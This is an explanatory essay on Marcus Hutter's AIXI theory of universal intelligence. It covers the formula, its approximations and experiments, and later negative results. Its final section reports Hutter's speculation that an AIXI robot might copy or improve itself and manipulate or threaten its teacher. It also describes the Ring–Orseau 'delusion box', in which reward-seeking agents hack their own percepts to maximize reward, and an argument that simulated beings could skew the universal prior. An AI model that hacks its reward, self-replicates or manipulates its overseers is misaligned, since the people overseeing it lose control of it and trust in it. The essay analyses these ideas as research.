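# Hutter's "One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence" and the AIXI research program

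## 2000 to 2011: the AIXI agent and its first working approximation

Universal artificial intelligence (UAI) is a mathematical theory of agents that start out ignorant of their world, learn about it, and act to collect reward. Marcus Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) is a short, mostly informal chapter that surveys what the field proved and built in its first ten years. Hutter, a computer scientist then at the Australian National University, also argues that general intelligence has a simple formal definition. Nearly all of the chapter concerns one agent, AIXI. Hutter defines AIXI in a single line but warns readers not to expect to understand it at first sight, so the chapter's claims are hard to judge without first studying AIXI.

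Hutter introduced the AIXI agent in a 62-page report in March 2000. That December, IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano, Switzerland, published a condensed version, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000). In the early papers, Hutter wrote the name as AIξ, where the Greek letter xi stands for the agent's model of the world.

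### The cycle of action, observation and reward

In cycle k, AIXI sends an action a_k to its environment, which returns a percept made up of an observation o_k (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward r_k. In a chess environment, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the agent's actions. The agent and environment exchange only actions and percepts, a separation that critics later attacked.

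*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Hutter and his student Shane Legg, describes a simple game in which two coins are tossed and a player guesses, before they settle, whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, since one head has probability 1/2 and the other outcomes have probability 1/4 each. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may be better, and a good player would notice the bias after a number of rounds and switch.

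If the player knew the bias from the start, there would be nothing to learn, and standard decision theory would cover the case. The player would work backwards from the last cycle, average over what the environment might do, and pick the action with the highest expected total reward. For the harder case of an unknown environment, Hutter borrowed from a theory of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff had published in 1964.

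### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff asked how to predict the next symbol of a sequence without knowing what produces it. Take a universal Turing machine U, an idealized computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. The chance that the coin spells out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2 to the power −ℓ. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

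$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over every program p whose output starts with x, so it includes every explanation that fits the data. Short programs dominate the sum because each extra bit halves a program's weight. The prediction for the next bit comes from comparing the total weight of the programs that continue x with a 1 to that of the programs that continue it with a 0.

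Why should this work? Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a proof for deterministic sequences that takes only a few lines. Suppose some program generates the whole sequence, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest one (its Kolmogorov complexity). Let a_t be the probability that the method gives to the symbol that actually comes at step t. For any number a between 0 and 1, (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a. Add this up over all steps. The logarithms on the right collapse into a single term, −½ ln of the probability of the entire sequence, and that probability is at least 2 to the power −K because the shortest program alone contributes that much. So

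$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-a_t)^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K$$

For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the total squared error over infinitely many predictions is therefore at most about 35. The errors must shrink to zero, but the bound does not show when they occur. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar bound for random sequences whose probabilities a computer can calculate, so the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones.

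The result depends a little on the choice of universal machine. One universal machine can simulate another with a fixed-length translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits for any sequence.

### The AIXI formula

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Hutter's step was to give each program the agent's actions as input, and then to plan with the resulting predictions. In the notation of the 2012 chapter, AIXI's action in cycle k is

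$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left, starting with the innermost sum. That sum covers every program q that, given the actions a_1 to a_m, outputs exactly the percepts o_1r_1 to o_mr_m. Those percepts include the ones the agent has already received, so a program that outputs any of them incorrectly contributes nothing. Each remaining program has a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(q), and the sum of these weights is the weight of one possible future.

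The square bracket is the reward that this future would bring, from now to the end of the agent's life in cycle m. The alternating sums and maxes in front of it compute the agent's plan. Each sum averages over percepts, which the agent does not control, and each max picks the best action. The agent will have seen the earlier percepts by the time it chooses a later action, so the max for that action must go inside the sums over those percepts.

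The formula also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. An equivalent form of the formula sums over probabilistic environments directly. The weights form the universal prior, and the weighted average of environments is the universal mixture, the ξ in the agent's original name.

A toy version with three programs instead of infinitely many shows how the agent works. There are two actions, L and R, and the agent runs for two cycles. Program A is 2 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for L and 0 for R. Program B is 3 bits long and gives 1 for R and 0 for L. Program C is 4 bits long and always gives 0. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The agent's only input is the reward.

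| First action | Reward seen | Programs left | Best second action | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | A | L | 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 |
| L | 0 | B, C | R | 1 × 1/8 = 1/8 |
| R | 1 | B | R | 2 × 1/8 = 1/4 |
| R | 0 | A, C | L | 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 |

Starting with L has the value 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and starting with R has the value 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the agent plays L. Dividing these unnormalized values by the total weight of the three programs, 7/16, gives expected rewards of about 1.43 and 1.14, without changing which is larger.

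If L pays 0, program A is eliminated because it predicted a 1. B and C remain with weights 1/8 and 1/16, or 2/3 and 1/3 after normalizing, and the agent switches to R. If R also pays 0, only C remains. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way, and it has no learning rule apart from the formula itself.

AIXI must consider infinitely many programs, some of which never halt, and no algorithm can determine in general which ones. AIXI is therefore only limit-computable. A program can produce a series of trial actions and eventually settle on the right one, but, as Hutter noted in a 2000 report, one can never be sure that it has settled. In the same report, he called the lifetime m the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

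### Legg–Hutter intelligence

An agent that is supposed to do well everywhere suggests a way of grading other agents: check how well they do everywhere. *Universal Intelligence* makes this a number. For a policy π,

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, V is the agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of μ. The measure averages this expected reward over all environments in E, giving more weight to simpler ones.

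IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has been most rewarding after each observation scores higher, but it still fails in some very simple worlds. In one, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times as much. The table learner mostly rests because it looks only one step ahead.

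AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure because of how the two are defined. Expected reward is linear in the environment's probabilities, so the weighted sum of a policy's scores over all environments equals its score in the weighted average of those environments. That average is the universal mixture, and AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward in it (assuming the same prior and reward convention). Legg and Hutter openly acknowledged that they derived the measure from an earlier ordering of agents, which Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

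The case for the measure has to rest on its ingredients, and the disputed one is the preference for simple environments. Legg and Hutter defend this preference by pointing to intelligence tests. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. A test that marks 10 as correct rewards Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. This shows that people regard using the razor as intelligent, but not that using it leads to success in the world. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the definition's idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor.

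Υ can't be computed exactly because K is incomputable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning Υ into a practical test and found that this "is not straightforward".

### AIXItl: a computable version with an impossible bill

From the beginning, Hutter paired AIXI with a version that a computer could run in principle. He rejected the obvious approach, which keeps the formula but admits only environment programs below some length and running time, after working out how much computation it would need. Even setting computation aside, the resulting agent is guaranteed to beat only agents that plan by the same exhaustive search, and in chess an exhaustive searcher with a reasonable time limit plays very poorly.

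AIXItl searches over policies instead. The t and l are limits on the computing time per cycle and on the length of the programs it considers. Each candidate program must output an action together with a number, its own estimate of the reward it can expect. Without some check a bad program could win by boasting, so AIXItl admits only programs that come with a formal proof that they never overestimate themselves. The procedure runs as follows:

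1. Write out every string of a chosen length l_P and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all remaining programs for at most t steps. A program that fails to finish gets a rating of zero.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, receive the next percept, and repeat from step 3.

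The computing time per cycle is of order t · 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, the factor 2^l is already about 10^30. Checking the proofs also requires a one-time setup time of order l_P² · 2^(l_P), which Hutter expected to be far larger.

Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof, where "good" refers to the rating that a program can justify. A program that acts well but can prove little about its future reward therefore gets a low rating and loses to a worse program that can prove more. Hutter listed this among the limitations, but doubted that sufficiently complex policies would produce good actions without some justification. Another difficulty is that the winning program may change from one cycle to the next, so each program must be able to continue a strategy that another began.

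### MC-AIXI-CTW

For most of the decade, the theory offered only an incomputable agent and a computable one that needed too much computation to run in practice. There were small exceptions, such as a brute-force version for repeated two-by-two games like the prisoner's dilemma. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), which Hutter co-wrote, introduced the first approximation that ran on a range of problems. It appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2011. The approximation kept the formula's division into prediction and planning but used a method for each that took much less computation.

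For prediction, "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces the class of all programs with a class of small decision trees. The agent records its whole history as a string of bits. A prediction suffix tree reads this string backward from the most recent bit, branching left or right at each bit until it reaches a leaf. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed earlier visits to that leaf, the estimated probability that the next bit is a 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so three ones and no zeros give 0.875. Bits that encode the agent's actions help select the leaf, but the tree does not predict them.

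No single tree is right for every environment, so the agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D, with a prior that halves for each extra bit needed to describe the tree. The number of trees explodes with depth. There are 26 at depth 3 and 458,330 at depth 5, and the experiments used depths from 32 to 96. Context tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression, gets the exact average anyway. It keeps one big tree and computes at each node n

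$$P_w^{n}=\tfrac12\,P_{\mathrm{count}}^{n}+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

The first term is the probability of the data if the tree stops at n and predicts from counts, and the second is the probability if it splits there into the branches n0 and n1. At the deepest level only the first term applies. Working up from there to the root gives the weighted sum over all the trees. Each new bit changes only the nodes on one path, about D of them. The published agent uses a separate context tree for each bit of the percept, which lets it exploit structure within an observation.

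Planning also had to be approximated. In TicTacToe, with 9 actions and 19,683 possible board observations, naively evaluating the formula just two moves ahead involves more than 31 billion branches. Veness and colleagues adapted UCT, a sampling method that had recently done well in computer Go. Each simulation starts from the present history and moves down a search tree, choosing actions that have either earned high rewards in earlier simulations or been tried only a few times, and drawing percepts from the context-tree model. When it reaches a history not yet in the tree, it adds a node, plays random actions up to the planning horizon, and then updates the average reward of every node on the path. After hundreds or thousands of simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward.

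The planner also updates the model temporarily with the percepts it samples during a simulation, so it can in principle value an action for the information it would provide. In practice the horizon was too short for this to produce enough exploration, so the agent also took random actions at a rate that declined over time. This is a common engineering fix and is not part of AIXI.

### What the experiments found

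Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems. Most were small benchmarks from the literature on partially observable environments, where one observation can correspond to several different situations. In Tiger, for instance, the agent faces two doors, one hiding gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (−100). Listening gives a reward of −1 and a hint that is right 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent must also stand up before opening a door, and listening helps only while it is seated. The agent received only bits, with no description of the rules.

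After a learning phase, the experimenters switched off random exploration and measured average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles. The table gives the resources needed for near-optimal play on the eight problems with a known optimum. Its last column is for an agent with the same learned model and number of simulations but a simpler planner, which compares first actions by random playouts without building a search tree.

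| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Average reward | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| TicTacToe (random opponent) | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
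| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues report that performance approached the optimum on all eight, with 0.1 to 12.6 seconds of search per action on a 2010 workstation. Two of the scores are easy to check. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the second player can average at most 1/18 against the perfect opponent used here. That is about 0.056, which rounds to the agent's score of 0.06. In TicTacToe, a win pays 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player can average more than 0.67 per move, and the agent averaged 0.60.

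The results look less impressive given how much experience the agent used, which was five million cycles for a three-card game and half a million for TicTacToe against an opponent who moves at random. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter paper on an earlier version of the agent, reports that the main difficulty in TicTacToe was learning not to lose at once by playing on an occupied square.

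The simpler planner, which serves as a useful control, matched or nearly matched the full search on most problems. It performed badly only on Extended Tiger, where the agent has to carry out several steps in the right order. So most of these problems tested how well the agent learned a model much more than how well it planned, as the experimenters also concluded.

Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two earlier general-purpose learners. U-Tree grows a tree of distinctions between histories and splits a branch when a statistical test suggests that the split would help to predict reward. Active-LZ bases its predictions on Lempel-Ziv compression, a family of methods used in common file formats. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both wherever they could run. Active-LZ learned much more slowly. On rock-paper-scissors it was still below the optimum after 100 million cycles, while an early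 version of MC-AIXI-CTW had needed one million. It could not run on TicTacToe because it has to list every possible percept in every cycle. U-Tree did well on most problems but became too slow for long runs. Veness and colleagues had to write their own U-Tree because no public version existed, and they tuned it separately for each problem. They also tuned their own agent's memory depth, horizon and exploration rate for each problem, so it did not adapt entirely unaided.

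The ninth problem was a version of Pacman in which the player sees only the adjacent walls and whatever is in its line of sight, and gets a rough smell of nearby food. It has about 10^60 underlying states and no known optimal policy. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when doing so is safe, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. The erratic behavior may have been because the agent used so little of its history. One cycle of the game takes 26 bits to encode and the context trees reached back about 96 bits, so the agent chose its moves using fewer than four past cycles.

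The main drawback of replacing all programs with short-memory trees is that the agent can learn fewer kinds of regularity. If the next percept depends only on a limited stretch of recent history, and that dependence doesn't change over time, the model provably converges to the truth. But the agent can't learn a regularity that reaches further back than its trees do, however much experience it gets, and one that needs a very large tree takes a prohibitive amount of experience to learn. Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

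## 2012 to 2018: the chapter's claims and what was later proved about them

Hutter published the 2012 chapter soon after the MC-AIXI-CTW experiments, which he thought had finally ended the complaint that UAI was only a theory. But he claimed much more for the theory than those experiments could test. He said AI had lacked agreed foundations for half a century and that AIXI supplies them.

Hutter argues that AI research mainly lacked an agreed definition of intelligence. Without one, researchers kept repeating the same arguments and could not measure their progress toward general intelligence. He compares this to the state of set theory after Russell's paradox exposed a contradiction in its foundations and before mathematicians agreed on formal axioms. He also thinks early AI researchers were wrong to build on deductive logic, though he concedes that his short history is a caricature. In UAI,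 Hutter instead starts with one definition of intelligence, the ability to perform well in a wide range of environments. He derives the best agent from it and only then looks for practical approximations.

If the definition is right, the familiar traits of intelligence should follow from it. Planning and learning are already in the formula, but the other traits would have to emerge because they help the agent collect reward. Logic, for instance, is not built into AIXI. Hutter regards it as the limiting case of induction in which probabilities come very close to 0 or 1, and he would like to see a proof that AIXI learns to reason logically when doing so increases its reward. He had no such proof, and none for creativity either. He reports only weak results even on whether AIXI predicts well when it is rewarded for correct predictions. He acknowledges that most of the claims in this part of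 the chapter have yet to be addressed.

### "Universal", "complete", "sound" and "optimal"

Hutter describes AIXI as apparently the first "sound and complete" theory of a universal optimal agent. He calls the agent "universal" because it can interact with any computable environment. "Sound" means only that the definition is internally consistent. "Complete" means that it leaves no gaps, whereas Bayesian statistics, for example, leaves the choice of prior open.

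Hutter calls AIXI optimal for several reasons. It is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. It combines Solomonoff's theory of prediction with sequential decision theory, each of which is optimal in its own domain. A variant of AIXI is also self-optimizing, meaning that in the long run it collects as much reward as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter adds that AIXI is "likely" optimal in stronger senses too, but says this is unproved.

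The claim of completeness has a gap. Hutter allows any "reasonable" universal machine U in the formula, but each choice gives a different prior. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, but nobody had proved the same for an agent that acts.

### Hutter's answers to critics

Hutter says that nobody has given a convincing argument that intelligence can't be formally defined, and that scientists have made other vague ideas precise, such as temperature, energy and infinity. This is a fair reason to try, but it doesn't show that the chapter's definition is the right one. Hutter also accepts that human intelligence may be messy and that it may never be possible to treat consciousness formally.

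Hutter uses two examples to argue that one line of mathematics could capture something as varied as intelligence. The map z → z² + c generates endlessly detailed fractals, and chemistry arises from the compact theory of quantum electrodynamics. These examples answer the objection in principle. But nobody can run AIXI to check whether creativity emerges, the way anyone can draw the fractal to see its detail, so the case for AIXI depends on proofs that Hutter did not yet have.

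The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that the mind is not a computer. For any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, there is a true statement the system cannot prove, and they held that a human mathematician can see that it is true. Hutter answers that the argument wrongly treats minds as infallible deductive machines. AIXI holds its beliefs only as probabilities, so the argument does not apply to it in this form. His reply is a good defense of machine intelligence in general but does not support AIXI in particular.

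Hutter offered MC-AIXI-CTW in answer to the complaint that AIXI is incomputable and therefore only a theory. This only partly answers the complaint, because the agent was limited to small prediction trees, and its scores provide little evidence about the universal part of the theory. The agent also relied on random exploration, which AIXI lacks, and the later theorems show that this was a serious omission in AIXI.

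### An agent that stops exploring

In 2010 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. An asymptotically optimal agent may make mistakes early on, but the value of its behavior must approach the best that any policy could achieve from the same point. AIXI can fail to meet this standard because it explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. For example, if the left lever of a machine always gives a reward of 0.5, and AIXI's prior makes it likely that the right lever breaks the machine for good, AIXI will keep pulling the left lever. Even if the right lever actually gives a reward of 1, AIXI will never find out, because it can learn about that lever only by pulling it.

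*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Hutter and his then doctoral student Jan Leike, shows that for any computable policy π, however foolish, one can construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow π. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

The construction uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent obeys π. After the first disobedient action, ν pays 0 forever. Leike and Hutter then mix the two:

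$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new mixture is a legitimate universal mixture because, like ξ, it gives positive weight to every environment in the class. If ε = 0.1 and rewards are scaled so that every policy's value lies between 0 and 1, the weights of ν and ξ are 1/2 and 1/20, a ratio of ten to one. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change this ratio, and their normalized weights stay at 10/11 and 1/11.

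Now compare the agent's options. Disobeying brings 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}=\frac{0.1}{1.1}\approx 0.091$$

Following π has the same value as it would under the ordinary mixture ξ, because ν matches ξ as long as the agent follows π. While this value is above 0.1, following π is the only optimal action. An agent that expects 0.11 from π will therefore keep following it as long as that expectation holds, even if some other action would have given a reward of 1 in every cycle.

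Leike and Hutter apply this to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, which is above 0.1, so a dogmatic AIXI would stick to it and do worse than random guessing. This helps to explain why Hutter could report so little about AIXI as a predictor. An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at the task because threats about the distant future can't influence it.

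Such priors are hard to exclude by requiring a natural universal machine, because it is hard to say what "natural" means. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 needs only about 4 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translation in the other direction is also short whenever π is a simple policy, such as "always do nothing". So a change of machine that adds only a few bits to program lengths, which is harmless in Solomonoff's theory of prediction, can completely change what AIXI does. Leike and Hutter also construct a prior for an agent with a finite lifetime under which every action in every cycle looks equally good. The machine that produces this prior is easier to dismiss, because its shortest program must be longer in bits than the agent's lifetime in cycles.

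These results also affect Legg–Hutter intelligence, which depends on the same choice of machine. AIXI is the most intelligent agent only when the measure uses AIXI's own prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights. For a suitable choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

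Pareto optimality holds for every universal prior, but it also holds for every policy. To see why, suppose some policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then another policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so the two policies must act differently after some history.

Leike and Hutter build an environment that reproduces that history step by step, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, or 0 forever if it takes any other. This environment is computable even if π is not, because a program for it needs only one finite history and one action. π earns more reward than the rival in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. Policies that do nothing or deliberately seek low rewards are therefore Pareto optimal too.

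Leike and Hutter conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain", and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine. Hutter thus in effect withdrew the strongest reading of his 2012 claims.

### What survives, and two replies

AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, and its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1. The dogmatic agent is wrong only about the actions it never tries.

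The self-optimizing result also stands, but only for restricted classes of environments. It cannot cover all computable ones. In one environment, choosing L on the first move brings a reward of 1 forever and choosing R brings 0 forever, while in another the rewards are reversed. No policy can do well in both, because the first move is irrevocable. The result does hold for ergodic Markov decision processes, provided that the agent looks further and further ahead over time. In these processes, the current observation contains everything relevant to the future, and the agent can always get back to where it was, so it can recover from any mistake.

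One reply to the negative results is to make the agent explore more. In a 2013 thesis, Tor Lattimore, another researcher in the program, defined BayesExp, an agent that adds extra exploration to Bayesian planning. Its shortfall from the best achievable value, averaged over time, goes to zero in every environment in AIXI's class, whichever universal machine sets the prior. No agent can meet the stricter standard, in which the shortfall itself must go to zero. But BayesExp has to explore even when it knows that the actions involved are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent that walks into an inescapable trap can also meet the weaker standard, because once inside, it does as well as any agent still could. Leike and Hutter therefore leave open which criterion of optimality is right.

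Cole Wyeth, a researcher who works on extending AIXI, accepts the theorems but doesn't think they reveal a defect in it. He argues that no prior represents pure ignorance. The choice of universal machine encodes some knowledge of the world, and it is sensible for an agent not to explore when exploring seems too risky given that knowledge. Someone could also correct the agent's misconceptions by supplying the missing experience. This would work on the dogmatic agent, because a single disobedient action followed by any reward above 0 would eliminate ν. Wyeth's reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up part of what Hutter claimed. Hutter wrote that AIXI would probably learn any learnable task better than any other "unbiased" agent, and on Wyeth's view there are no unbiased agents.

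Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that intelligent beings in simulated universes could even manipulate the universal prior. According to the restatement of his argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020), some short programs simulate whole universes in which such beings evolve, and these beings could predict our observations accurately for a time, then skew the predictions when an important decision depends on them. Wyeth at first rejected the argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth no longer finds it obviously flawed but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

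### How incomputable is AIXI?

Hutter's description of AIXI as limit-computable also needed qualification. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, first prove that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then run it to create an adversarial environment, which gives a reward of 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would and 1 in every cycle after it deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture. AIXI gets no reward in it and learns to predict this correctly, so its expected reward must eventually fall below w. But deviating always has an expected reward of at least w, because the environment would then give a reward of 1 forever. AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

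Limit-computability is a weaker requirement. A limit-computable problem is one that a computer could solve if it also had a device that always knew whether a given program halts. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must meet at least this standard to be of any use to practical research, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything beyond it. Their results for AIXI come to this:

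| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Not settled | Limit-computable |
| Infinite horizon, iterative value function | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |
| Infinite horizon, recursive value function | Not settled | Limit-computable |

The negative entries hold for at least some universal machines. An agent is near-optimal if its expected reward always stays within a fixed small margin of the best possible.

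Exact optimality is harder because of ties. A program can compute increasingly accurate estimates of two actions' values, and if the values differ, the better action's estimate will eventually stay higher. If the values are equal, the estimates may keep switching order forever. The one-line formula in Hutter's chapter has a finite lifetime, so it belongs in the first row. Comparing estimates may never settle on an action for this formula, but the known bounds leave open whether another procedure would. The margin removes the difficulty and sacrifices little optimality, since Leike and Hutter can let it shrink toward zero as the agent ages.

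The iterative and recursive value functions differ in how they treat environments that may end. The iterative one, which Hutter had used for infinite horizons, counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. The recursive one counts every reward the agent receives. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 once and then zeros forever. An agent that maximizes the iterative value chooses the second action, and one that maximizes the recursive value chooses the first.

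The iterative version is also harder to compute because it requires checking that a future goes on forever. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle, and another gives a reward of 1 in every cycle if the answer to a certain mathematical question is yes. No limit-computable procedure can answer that question. The two actions differ in value by more than 1/9, so any agent that always comes within 1/9 of the optimum would have to answer it. The recursive version avoids this problem, and its near-optimal form is the limit-computable ideal agent that Leike and Hutter were looking for.

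### The compression prize and the arcade games

Hutter also used the chapter to promote the Hutter Prize, a contest he had founded in 2006 on the idea that good compression requires good prediction, and so a kind of intelligence. The prize now rewards programs that compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists the record as 110,793,128 bytes, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. On a separate benchmark with the same file, *tufazip* (He, 2026) reached 105,388,353 bytes with a neural network. But *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that this took two Nvidia B200 GPUs about a week, far beyond the prize's limits of 10 gigabytes of memory and roughly 50 hours.

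Encouraged by the Pacman result, Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn the hundreds of other arcade games from the 1980s by trial and error. His boldest practical forecast in the chapter was that this was feasible for a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW.

A single algorithm did come close to this within a few years, but it was not a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW. In 2015 DeepMind, an AI company Legg co-founded, reported an agent that learned 49 Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score. It used the same design and settings for every game, but trained separately on each, and it roughly matched or beat a professional human tester on more than half of them. Legg and Veness co-authored the paper. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual test set.

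Both agents used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from experience to estimate the future reward of each action. They kept no mixture of environments and did not search ahead through possible futures. Exploration was a problem for these agents too. The 2015 agent scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves. Agent57 learned to play it well with the help of an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

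## 2011 to 2025: the objection that AIXI is not part of the world it models

An arcade game cannot damage the computer that plays it. Hutter's 2012 chapter also describes an agent that its environment could damage, a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain released into society. The robot observes through a camera and microphone and acts through a loudspeaker and limb motors. Its reward combines its own condition, such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from a teacher. It starts with almost no knowledge of the world, so without a teacher it would run out of battery.

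Hutter asks how such a robot would behave and gives short answers, which he presents as hints about largely unexplored questions.

| Would the robot... | Hutter's answer |
|---|---|
| hack its own reward system, as a drug user does? | Likely no, because it would die and its long-term reward would be small |
| copy itself? | Likely yes, if it believes that copies serve its goals |
| kill itself? | Likely yes if its upbringing leads it to expect maximal reward forever afterward, and likely no if it expects minimal reward |
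| improve itself? | Likely yes, because this increases reward |
| manipulate its teacher? | It might manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward (he gives no likelihood) |

Hutter also leaves open how AIXI would treat another AIXI, and whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself, including parts of its own algorithm. Both questions depend on whether AIXI's hypotheses about the world can include anything like AIXI.

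Hutter calls AIXI "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means only that it exchanges actions and percepts with that environment. Later critics reserve the word for an agent that is physically part of its environment, so that the environment can alter or destroy it. AIXI's formula excludes this possibility by assuming that the agent will keep choosing the best action in every later cycle, whatever happens to the robot running it.

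### The delusion box

When Hutter answered "likely no" on reward hacking, he cited a paper that reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what agents like AIXI would do if they could alter their own percepts. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces percepts as usual, and a "delusion box", which can change each percept before it reaches the agent. Each of the agent's actions consists of a move in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

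AIXI's reward is part of its percept, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle. It will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

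$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If it expects to earn 0.5 honestly, it needs to be about 67% sure. Ring and Orseau made similar arguments for three other agents, which differ from AIXI in what they seek.

| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner (such as AIXI) | Reward | Sets its reward to 1 |
| Goal seeker | Percepts that show it has reached a goal | Produces those percepts directly |
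| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next percept | Makes its percepts predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | Percepts that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Avoids constant use, because the box hides the inner environment it wants to learn about |

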